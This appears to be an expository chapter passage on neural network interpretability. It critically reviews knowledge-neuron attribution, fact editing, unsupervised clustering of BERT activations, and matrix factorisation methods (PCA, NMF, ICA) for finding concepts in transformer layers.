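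To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. They then compared the top-scoring word with the actual next word in the passage that most strongly activated the matching key. From layer 11 upwards, the two words matched in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers, the rate was close to zero.

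A single neuron rarely determines what the block contributes. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical text. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top word was not the top word of any single neuron's value. The comparison to a memory describes the form of the computation well, but these results don't suggest that a neuron stores an answer by itself.

### Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

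Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a small number of these neurons express a particular fact. They wrote facts as triples, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and had BERT-base fill in the blank in "The capital of Ireland is __". The model has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They scored each neuron at the position of the blank by

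score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where w is the neuron's activation and P(a) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is set to a. P′ is the gradient, the rate at which this probability changes. The integral averages the gradient while α raises the activation from zero to its original value, so the method is called integrated gradients. In practice, they averaged over 20 evenly spaced points.

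Suppose the probability of "Dublin" rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 2, then stays level, and that the neuron's actual activation is 4. The gradient at 4 is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient at this point would treat the neuron as irrelevant. Ferrando and colleagues give this problem, called saturation, as one reason researchers introduced integrated gradients. That method multiplies the activation by the average gradient between 0 and 4, which is 0.1, so the neuron's score is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

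Setting the neuron to zero would lower the probability by exactly this amount (0.6 − 0.2). The formula as written changes only one neuron at a time, so the score always equals the effect of ablating that neuron. In practice, the method is faster than ablation because a computer can calculate the gradients for all the neurons in one pass. It then has to scale many neurons together, so the scores only approximate single ablations. Dai and colleagues probably scaled neurons together, since they needed just 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, and ablating every neuron separately would take more than 330,000 runs of the model.

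A neuron may score highly because of a prompt's wording rather than the fact it expresses. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used an average of 8.63 paraphrases of each fact. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that appeared for more than a certain percentage of the prompts. Starting at 70%, they adjusted this percentage for each relation in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

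The result was 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. The adjustment largely determined this number, so it is not evidence that BERT uses about four neurons for a fact.

### Suppressing, amplifying and editing

Dai and colleagues compared the neurons their method found with those from a baseline that uses the same filter but scores neurons by activation. They tested both sets on 27,738 facts from 34 relations.

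| | Knowledge neurons | Most active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes, so suppressing the neurons would lower a probability of 40% to about 28%. The drop is not an independent test of the score, because the score already estimates how much probability the model loses without a neuron. But the comparison does show that how active a neuron is poorly predicts how much it affects the output.

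A more independent test used text from web pages. The knowledge neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first. In the paper's examples, the neurons for Ireland's capital responded more strongly to sentences that call Dublin the capital than to one that praises it as a destination.

To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the rows of W_out that belong to its neurons:

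v_new = v − t + 8t′

Here v is the old row, and t and t′ are the word vectors of the old and the new answer. The edit removed the old answer from first place in 48.5% of cases and put the new one there in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons gave figures of 4.7% and 0%.

They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the rows of 20 neurons to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answers. Erasing place of birth more than doubled perplexity on that relation, from 1,450 to 2,996, and raised it by only 1.1% on other relations. But BERT predicted birthplaces poorly even before the erasure, since a perplexity of 1,450 is about what it would get by spreading its probability evenly over 1,450 words. Erasing citizenship, where perplexity started at 28, raised it by only 36.7%.

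### Grammatical number as a "fact"

Attribution doesn't show what a neuron represents. Sajjad and colleagues note that Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only predictions that stand for a concept. If a neuron raises the probability of "Dublin", Dai and colleagues count it as a neuron for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital. But the neuron could instead respond to capitals in general, or to sentences that need a place name. Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 neurons on average, so some of the neurons probably aren't specific to a single fact.

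*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to search BERT for neurons linked to determiner-noun agreement, which is clearly not a fact about the world. The prompts tested whether the determiner matched its noun, as in "Carl cures those horses" and not "that horses". The search returned one neuron for 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and another for all pairs with "these" or "those". By the usual measures, agreement was as localised as facts were, and its neurons were in the same top layers.

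Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of words such as "both" and "several", so its effect is not limited to the two determiners used in the search. But the probability of "scattered" fell too, and this word can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting"), though it usually comes before a plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

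Ablating the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice. Even in the set with the largest drop, accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8%. In tests on facts by Yao and colleagues, edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

They also examined ROME, an editing method from 2022 that rewrites the weights of an MLP block. Its edits succeeded in at least 96% of cases but did not carry over to related sentences. After one edit, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the capital of Canada but still continued a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital. After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain".

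Niu and colleagues argue from these results that MLP blocks store patterns of word use, which they do not count as knowledge. The grammar experiment is their most convincing evidence, because it shows that a high score can reflect either a fact or a habit of wording. The failed edits are harder to interpret. An edit may fail because the block holds no knowledge, or because the model also stores the information in places the edit did not reach. The dispute is also partly about what counts as "knowledge", since Niu and colleagues require a fact to hold when one reverses the sentence or replaces a word with a synonym.

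*Knowledge Localization* (2024), from the same month, keeps the idea of knowledge neurons but drops the assumption that a fact always has the same ones, which it reports is false for many facts. It proposes instead that the neurons depend on the query. A method based on this idea was 8% and 9% better than two baselines at erasing facts from LLaMA3-8b.

### Localised and distributed facts in 2026

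The attribution method is still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to find neurons for knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them to make a model less biased. Other recent papers are more sceptical. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes doubts about whether interventions on knowledge neurons localise knowledge. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes integrated gradients as often imprecise but accepts that research has consistently linked knowledge to the MLP blocks.

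*Darkness Visible* (2026) applies Dai and colleagues' scoring method to one layer, using 20 prompts. Eight neurons ranked in the top 20 by score for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that these neurons control the flow of information and do not store facts. But by the original formula, zeroing a high-scoring neuron should lower the probability. Either the neurons interact when zeroed together, or the ranking included neurons with a large negative effect. The experiment covers only 20 prompts and one layer, so it gives more reason to distrust the score than to conclude that no neuron stores facts.

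The best recent evidence for localisation concerns people and places instead of single facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, gave Qwen2.5-7B varied prompts about 200 popular entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each entity they looked for the MLP neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation, using

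score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where z is the activation relative to its normal level. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. They then multiplied its activation by a negative number, which is more drastic than ablation. For Obama's neuron, a factor of −3 reduced a measure of how well the model recalled facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. The test worked for 131 of the 200 neurons.

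Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated a single neuron. When they used the entity's own neuron, the correct answer was among the five most likely continuations for 63.3% of the questions that the model could answer with the name present. With another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which they concede may make the results optimistic.

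Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a model needs to recall a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation through only some of the layers and filled in the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. Most facts required several layers, often non-adjacent. Most facts could also be recalled through at least one alternative set of layers, which was deeper and longer than the set the model normally uses. This redundancy would help explain why ablating a few neurons seldom changes an answer.

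The two findings are compatible if an early neuron identifies the person and several later layers supply the facts. But nobody has shown both steps in the same model. Hochman and colleagues studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Yona and colleagues tested versions of both models and found that single neurons had weaker effects in them than in Qwen2.5-7B.

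## Grouping representations without labels: latent concepts in BERT

Probes and the search for knowledge neurons find only what researchers thought to look for. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* that choosing the labels beforehand also introduces human bias into the interpretation. They therefore grouped the activation vectors of words by similarity before asking people what the words in each group had in common.

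### Building clusters one merger at a time

"Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT" uses 250,000 random sentences of news text, about 5 million tokens, and stores the vector of each selected word at every layer of BERT-base. These vectors depend on context, so two occurrences of "bank" can end up in different clusters.

The algorithm, agglomerative clustering, starts with each occurrence as a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time until K are left. Ward's criterion determines which two. It selects the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the averages of their clusters. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B members, the increase is

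cost = (n_A × n_B) / (n_A + n_B) × ‖mean_A − mean_B‖²

For the seven words of the invented sentence about Ana's journey, the first four mergers are these:

| Merger | Cost | Clusters left |
|---|---|---|
| left + reached | 0.5 | 6 |
| Rome + Oslo | 1 | 5 |
| May + June | 2.5 | 4 |
| Ana + (left, reached) | 7.5 | 3 |

With K = 4, the clusters are the verbs, the cities, the months and Ana alone. With K = 3, Ana joins the two verbs, because adding it to the cities would increase the clustering objective more, by 8.3. The resulting cluster has no obvious name. Dalvi and colleagues set K to 1,000 for each layer to avoid clusters of more than 1,000 tokens without creating many clusters with fewer than five different words.

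Memory was the main constraint, because the algorithm needs the distance between every pair of vectors. Doubling the number of vectors quadruples the memory needed. About 200,000 vectors took 400 gigabytes, so all 5 million tokens would take about 250 terabytes. The researchers therefore kept only about 210,000 occurrences. They dropped words that appeared only once, words that appeared more than ten times, and all closed-class words, such as "the" and "of". This means the clusters can't show how BERT organises grammatical words, the group whose predictions worsened most when Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information.

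### What people saw in the clusters

Three annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They first judged whether each cluster was meaningful and, if so, named it. They then saw its sibling, the neighbouring cluster in the tree of mergers, and judged whether the two together formed a meaningful group.

After disagreements were resolved, 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) counted as meaningful, as did 142 of 187 sibling pairs (75.9%). Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But these figures measure each annotator's agreement with the final answer, which that annotator helped to shape, so the annotators probably agreed less with one another. The annotators also didn't judge any random groups of words, so we don't know how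 often people would find a common theme in those.

These are some of the words in three of the clusters:

| Annotators' label | Words |
|---|---|
| Sea animals | salmon, shellfish, trout, catfish, crabs, eel, octopus, squid |
| Actions of the face | gaze, laugh, tears, blushing, frown, giggle, smirk, wink |
| Negative actions | cripple, decimate, disqualify, hijacked, trashed, undervalue, underpins |

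The second cluster mixes verbs with nouns such as "tears". The third includes "underpins", which isn't negative but may be there because it begins like "undervalue".

Other clusters make finer distinctions than the usual tags. The Penn Treebank has one tag for all cardinal numbers, but the clustering separated decimals in percentages ("9.6%") from decimals in sums of money ("9.6 billion Euros"). Another cluster, which matches no category in standard tag sets, combined "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that doesn't mention anyone's sex. Dalvi and colleagues interpret this as a bias that BERT learned from its training text.

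The annotators produced 174 labels, of which 152 describe meaning and only one describes syntax. These counts are weak evidence about the importance of syntax in BERT's final layer, because the annotators were told to consider meaning first and the grammatical words were missing.

To turn the labelled clusters into a larger resource, Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to assign new words to them. Assigning each word to the cluster with the nearest average had worked badly because the clusters were irregularly shaped. The classifier's precision on held-out data was 75%, so they accepted only assignments it gave a probability of at least 0.97. They applied it to 2 million more sentences to produce BERT ConceptNet, a dataset of 997,195 labelled words. The classifier therefore assigned nearly all of the dataset's labels, extrapolating from 279 clusters that people had examined.

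Researchers can use the dataset to train probes for concepts that no linguist had defined. In a first trial with linguistic correlation analysis, 19 neurons were enough for the label "Muslim names", compared with 74 for persons in general. This difference is expected because a narrower category contains fewer different words.

### Matching clusters with linguists' categories

Annotators could not name the clusters of every layer, so Dalvi and colleagues also compared clusters with existing categories automatically. They counted a cluster as aligned with a category if at least 90% of the cluster's words belonged to that category. In the final layer, 30% of the clusters aligned with a part-of-speech tag and 23% with a pattern of capital letters. No other type of category matched more than 10% of the clusters. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the 30% rose to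 50%. Many clusters therefore distinguish nouns from verbs but not finer classes.

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) applied the same rule to every layer of seven models. The table gives the percentage of clusters that aligned with any of the paper's categories, then with parts of speech alone.

| Model | Any category | Part of speech, fine tags | Part of speech, broad classes |
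|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 17% | 39% |
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 13% | 42% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 18% | 43% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 16% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 17% | 42% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% | 24% | 47% |

The clusters from the two multilingual models match the categories best, and Sajjad and colleagues speculate that a harder training task makes a model learn more about language. Part of the lead arises because multilingual models split words into smaller pieces, and many of their clusters share only a string of letters, which counts as a category. But these models also lead on parts of speech, where this explanation applies less directly.

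In the lower layers, words in the same cluster tend to share a letter string, a suffix or a category from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Clusters match parts of speech and syntactic categories best around layers 8 to 10. A word's WordNet category is the same in every sentence, so the early vectors, which contain little context, can capture it. Whether "run" is a noun or a verb depends on the sentence, so the vector needs more context to capture that. The structural probe also works best near this range, at layer 7 of BERT-base.

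Between 27.6% (XLM-R) and 56.4% (XLNet) of the clusters matched no category. Some of these mix two categories, such as country names and their adjectives. Others contain several forms of verbs with related meanings, which makes them broader than a single verb tag but narrower than the whole class of verbs. Sajjad and colleagues write that combinations of three categories explain a majority of clusters, but their figures support this only for the multilingual models. Combinations of up to three part-of-speech tags cover 65% of the clusters in XLM-R but 38% in BERT-cased.

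### Letting a probe invent its own subclasses

Two years earlier, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) had proposed a method between a probe and a clustering algorithm in *Asking without Telling*. They argued that plain clustering mostly returns whatever dominates the vectors, such as a word's sense, and gives the researcher little control. Their method, latent subclass learning, trains a classifier on a yes-or-no task, for example whether a phrase is a named entity, and the classifier learns to group the entities into types without labels for those types.

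The classifier calculates N scores for each phrase, one for each possible subclass, and combines them into a single probability:

P(yes) = S / (1 + S), where S = e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_N)

If the two subclasses have scores of 2 and −1, S is 7.39 + 0.37 = 7.76, so P(yes) is 0.89. The phrase belongs to the first subclass because that score is higher. The training labels include only whether "yes" is correct, not the type of entity.

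This formula allows the classifier to use only one subclass, so Michael and colleagues added two terms to the loss. One penalises uneven use of the subclasses, and the other penalises uncertainty about which subclass a single phrase belongs to. For named entities in BERT-large, with N = 32, these terms raised the effective number of subclasses from 2.85 to 7.00, compared with 9.71 for the human labels.

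They then compared the subclasses with the human labels. The score below is high if phrases with the same label are grouped together and separated from phrases with other labels.

| Human label | BERT-large | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |

ELMo had a clear category for people, while BERT mixed them with countries and nationalities. The human scheme for numbers separates cardinals ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but both models grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger numbers apart. Both models also split the main semantic roles, such as who performs an action, into many finer ones, perhaps because these roles mean different things for different verbs.

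When a category appears without labels, that is good evidence that it is prominent in the vectors. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a missing category is only weak evidence that the vectors don't encode it. They found no distinct category for people in BERT-large, yet the annotators of BERT-base's clusters named separate groups of actors, first names and footballers. Dalvi and colleagues object that the yes-or-no task influences which concepts emerge, but any task that lets researchers direct the search will have that influence.

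### One cluster per word

Plain clustering also requires an arbitrary choice, the number of clusters, K. Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard methods for choosing it. With the elbow method, they looked for the point where extra clusters stop helping much, but found none. The silhouette method, which favours well-separated clusters, gave ten, far too few to be useful. They settled on 1,000 after trying values from 200 to 1,600.

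The layer trends looked much the same with 600 clusters, but the percentage of aligned clusters is less reliable. A cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective", so splitting the data into tiny clusters raises the percentage without revealing anything.

A more basic problem is that each occurrence of a word belongs to exactly one cluster, even though it has many properties at once. Annotators could give a cluster several labels, but that doesn't help when a word's properties fit different clusters. One cluster in BERT ConceptNet contains "Attackers", "Backlash", "Ceasefire" and "Clashes", all at the start of a sentence. "Clashes" in the middle of a sentence may be in a different cluster, even with the same meaning. Methods that describe a vector as a sum of overlapping components don't have to choose a single group for each occurrence.

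### Cheaper clustering and labels from ChatGPT

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, dealt with the memory problem by switching to K-Means. This algorithm starts with K provisional centres, then repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It doesn't need the distances between pairs of words, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of vectors, N, rather than N².

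They tested it on BERT models that they had first trained further to tag words, and counted how many clusters had at least 95% of their words in one category (alignment) and how many categories had at least one such cluster (coverage). These are the results for parts of speech in the last layer, with K = 600:

| Algorithm | Words clustered | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
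| K-Means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| K-Means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

K-Means does at least as well on the same data and improves with more. In Llama-2, a larger model without the extra training, more data improved coverage by 26%. But the scores measure agreement with predefined categories, which clustering was supposed to make unnecessary. K-Means tends to produce compact, round clusters, whereas Dalvi and colleagues had found irregular ones. If some of the irregular clusters held concepts that no tag set contains, losing them would not lower the scores.

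Human labelling was the other bottleneck. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT to label the clusters instead. Human judges found 90.7% of its labels acceptable, and the method labelled about 39,000 clusters. Even an acceptable label may be one of several that fit the same words, and it isn't evidence that the model groups those words for the reason the label describes.

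### Clusters and the model's output

Neither the annotation nor the alignment shows that a model uses its clusters. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) comes a little closer to showing this by looking for clusters tied to a task. In sentiment classification, it counts a cluster as positive if nearly all the cluster's words come from positive sentences, but this is still only a correlation. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) starts with the words that matter most for a prediction, finds the cluster each belongs to, and has a language model explain what the words in that cluster share. This connects clusters with predictions, but a word can matter for reasons other than the property its cluster shares.

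*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) takes a more direct approach by intervening on the activations. It treats a cluster's average vector as a direction and projects it out, as amnesic probing does with a probe's direction. A cluster's average also contains whatever all words have in common, so removing it may do damage unrelated to the concept unless one subtracts the overall average first.

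Researchers still cluster activations, mostly with newer algorithms. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies K-Means to models of program code and compares the clusters with the code's syntax trees. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) trains a small network to replace each activation vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, then rebuild the original vector from that entry. Once trained, the network can assign new words to entries directly, but each word still gets only one entry.

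*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compresses the activations with UMAP, then looks for dense regions with HDBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. A language model names each cluster from its most frequent tokens, a few contexts and the model's most frequent next-word predictions. The paper treats these names as hypotheses and doesn't use them to evaluate the clusters.

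## Splitting activations into components: PCA, NMF and ICA

Matrix factorisation describes each activation vector as a sum of components, so unlike clustering it doesn't have to put each occurrence of a word into a single group. Researchers write the activations at one layer as a matrix X, with one row per token and one column per neuron, and look for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

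X ≈ S · D

Each of the k rows of D is a direction, and each row of S gives the weights of those directions in one token's vector. Many pairs of S and D fit equally well, because you can rotate the directions and undo the rotation in the weights. Each method therefore adds its own constraint. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) points out that even K-Means fits this scheme, if every token must have one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

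### What each method asks for

Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the tokens' activations vary most, meaning the v that maximises the variance of X · v. Each later direction has the greatest remaining variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For any k, the first k directions reconstruct the activations with the smallest squared error possible using k directions. But a direction can have a large variance because several concepts contribute to it.

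Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in S or D, so it builds each row by adding parts that cannot cancel one another. On images, these parts include eyes and noses. Activations are often negative, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that preprocessing them to make them non-negative may distort their structure. Semi-NMF requires only the weights to be non-negative. The four-entry dictionary for the sentence about Ana's journey is an example, because its directions include negative numbers but its weights do not.

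Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the weights of different components are statistically independent. A mixture of independent quantities tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so ICA looks for the least Gaussian directions. It first centres the data and whitens it, which means transforming X into a matrix Z whose columns all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. It then chooses a rotation R, with S = Z · R, to maximise

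Σ ( mean of G(s_j) − mean of G(ν) )², summed over the columns s_j of S

where ν is a Gaussian variable with variance 1. The usual algorithm, FastICA, often takes G(s) = log cosh(s). With G(s) = s⁴, each term is the squared difference between the column's kurtosis and 3, the value for a Gaussian.

### Two mixed concepts

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a text of 100 tokens contains two concepts, city names and first words of sentences. Each occurs on 10 tokens, including one where both occur, as expected if they were independent. A city name adds (2, 1) to the activation vector, and the first word of a sentence adds (1, 2).

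| Token | Number of tokens | Activations | PCA, after whitening | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 81 | (0, 0) | (−0.47, 0) | (−0.33, −0.33) |
| City | 9 | (2, 1) | (1.89, 2.36) | (3, −0.33) |
| First word | 9 | (1, 2) | (1.89, −2.36) | (−0.33, 3) |
| City as first word | 1 | (3, 3) | (4.24, 0) | (3, 3) |

PCA returns the directions (1, 1), with a variance of 0.81, and (1, −1), with a variance of 0.09. The first component is high for both concepts. The second is positive for cities and negative for first words, and it has the same value for a city that begins a sentence as for an ordinary word. PCA cannot find both concepts because its directions must be perpendicular, and the concepts' directions, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are only 37 degrees apart.

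Whitening makes the two concepts' directions perpendicular, so a rotation is enough to find them. Variance no longer helps to choose the rotation, because it is 1 in every direction. Kurtosis does help. It is 5.6 for both PCA components and rises to 8.1 when one rotates them by 45 degrees, which is the maximum. Each ICA component is then 3 where its concept is present and −0.33 elsewhere. (ICA can't determine a component's sign, so it might equally return −3 and 0.33.)

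NMF can rebuild the activations exactly from (2, 1) and (1, 2), but also from (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the original neurons. In this example, ruling out negative numbers isn't enough to identify the concepts.

The example suits ICA because the concepts are rare and independent, and there are no more of them than neurons. But concepts in real text are often correlated. PCA and ICA also return at most as many directions as there are neurons, so neither could produce the four directions for Ana's three-neuron sentence. With all of these methods, the researcher must choose the number of components or accept the maximum.

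### NMF on one text at a time

Sajjad and colleagues knew of only one use of matrix factorisation on language-processing models, a 2020 blog post by Alammar. Alammar also made the method available in Ecco, a software library for inspecting transformers. The user runs a model on a text, and NMF splits the matrix of neuron activations into a chosen number of factors. Each factor is a group of neurons that tend to be active on the same tokens, and the user works out what those tokens have in common.

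The survey lists one of the method's advantages as finding groups of neurons without labels. It also lists two limitations: the right number of factors is unknown, and the result explains only the text being analyzed. These limitations are related, because a sentence of twelve tokens can be rebuilt exactly from twelve factors, one per token. When the text is short and there are many factors, there is therefore little reason to expect a factor to represent anything general.

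The restriction to one text comes from the choice of input. Researchers can instead stack tokens from thousands of texts in one matrix, as Yun and colleagues did in 2021 with a method that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as similar to semi-NMF.

### The same axes in seven languages

Researchers had been applying ICA to language data since at least 2010, mostly to word vectors that don't depend on context. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, asked whether ICA finds the same components in different languages. They took 300-dimensional fastText vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and ran ICA on each language separately.

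They could interpret many components from the words with the highest values. In a separate set of English vectors, one component was high for cars and another for Italian things, and "ferrari" was high on both. To compare languages, they used translations to correlate each English component with each component of another language, then paired the best matches. Components for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in all seven languages. This procedure will always find some best match, but it matched PCA components much less clearly.

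They found a similar match between English fastText and BERT-base, using the vectors of 100,000 tokens in context. The shared components included first names, verbs and numbers.

The interpretability test added a random word, the intruder, to the five words with the highest values on a component. If the five words share a theme, the intruder should be farther from them than they are from one another. ICA scored 1.57 on this measure, compared with 1.13 for PCA and 1.26 for varimax, an older method that also rotates the axes. The score is computed automatically, so it doesn't show that people would find the themes convincing.

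A stricter test is whether the matched components are enough to translate words. The table shows how often the nearest word in the target language was the correct translation, averaged over five languages. For the last column, Yamagiwa and colleagues first randomly rotated and rescaled each language's vectors.

| Method | Original vectors | Distorted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, fitted to translations | 84.7% | 55.3% |
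| Rotation, fitted to translations | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The distortion hardly affects ICA, because whitening removes it up to a rotation. Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that ICA performed comparably to the supervised methods, but on these vectors it was comparable only to the fitted rotation, and only after distortion. On the original vectors, ICA was 65 points behind. It did better (43.3%) on vectors that other researchers had already aligned across languages. The components therefore seem to capture themes that languages share, but calling the axes "universal" is too strong, because they give the right translation for only one word in five.

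### Groups of neurons in the MLP

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied semi-NMF to MLP activations from many texts, so its results are not limited to a single input. The algorithm alternates between improving the directions and improving the weights. It keeps only the largest entries in each direction and sets the rest to zero, so each component is a small group of neurons. Multiplying a component by W_out gives the vector that the group adds to the residual stream, and the weights in S show which tokens the component came from.

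They extracted 100 to 400 components per layer from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o-mini described each component from the texts where that component had the highest weight, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the components responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. The components did about as well on this test as public SAEs trained on the MLP's output, and better than new SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of components.

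Shafran and colleagues tested whether the components affect the output by amplifying one at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each continuation expressed the described concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer they tested, and often matched or exceeded the difference of means. The researchers say the difference of means also picks up unrelated concepts from its labelled sentences.

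The comparison with public SAEs is uneven because Shafran and colleagues compared 100 semi-NMF components with 100 random directions from much larger dictionaries. A method that summarises a layer in 100 components will tend to find broad patterns, which may be easier to describe and to steer with. The SAEs of equal size avoid this problem, but they were trained on little data. Shafran and colleagues always used fewer than 500 components and left open whether the method works with thousands. They also left out PCA and ICA, citing earlier findings that these did worse than SAEs in causal tests.

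In a further experiment, the components for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared core raised the scores of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by between 0.5 and 4.5 and lowered the scores of other days in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved neighbouring days. For example, amplifying Saturday's neurons also raised Sunday's score.

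### Why standard ICA failed on transformer activations

ICA had a poor reputation as a tool for language models, partly because SAE researchers had used it as a baseline and found it weaker than SAEs. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that the algorithm had often failed to run properly. They wanted to get a first view of a layer with fewer resources than training an SAE requires. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, needed 4 to 16 billion training tokens for each SAE and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations.

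A study collected one million residual-stream activations per layer from each of three models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base) and analysed the models' tables of token vectors. On GPT-2, standard FastICA produced an acceptable result for only 2 of the 12 layers.

Liu and Han identified two main reasons why FastICA can fail to converge on a layer. A few tokens have extremely large activation vectors, which distort the whitening and slow down the search. FastICA also accepts a result only when every component has stopped changing, so a few oscillating components can cause it to reject a whole layer. Liu and Han therefore rescaled every activation vector to length 1 before whitening, and accepted a layer if 95% of its components had stopped changing.

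| Layers of GPT-2 accepted | All components must settle | 95% are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Activations rescaled to length 1 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. They kept the unsettled components of accepted layers but marked them as unstable.

More data did not consistently help. With rescaled activations, FastICA met the strict rule on 9 layers with 1,000 tokens, 5 with 3,000 and 8 with a million. A component has settled when the algorithm stops changing it, but a different sample of text might still give a different component.

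### Labelling the components

For each model, Liu and Han drew 50 random components from those that had settled. An annotator looked at each component's highest-scoring examples, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate the component. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on a sentence about waiting for a dragon before a fight and 0.2 on one with the same structure about waiting for dinner guests.

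The annotators found a label for 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127. A second expert tested these 127 with further sentences and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. Random sampling makes this better evidence than a few hand-picked examples, and the new sentences could have shown a label to be wrong. But the second expert knew the original labels. Liu and Han also did not compare these results with labels for random directions or SAE features, so it is unclear how much of the success is specific to ICA.

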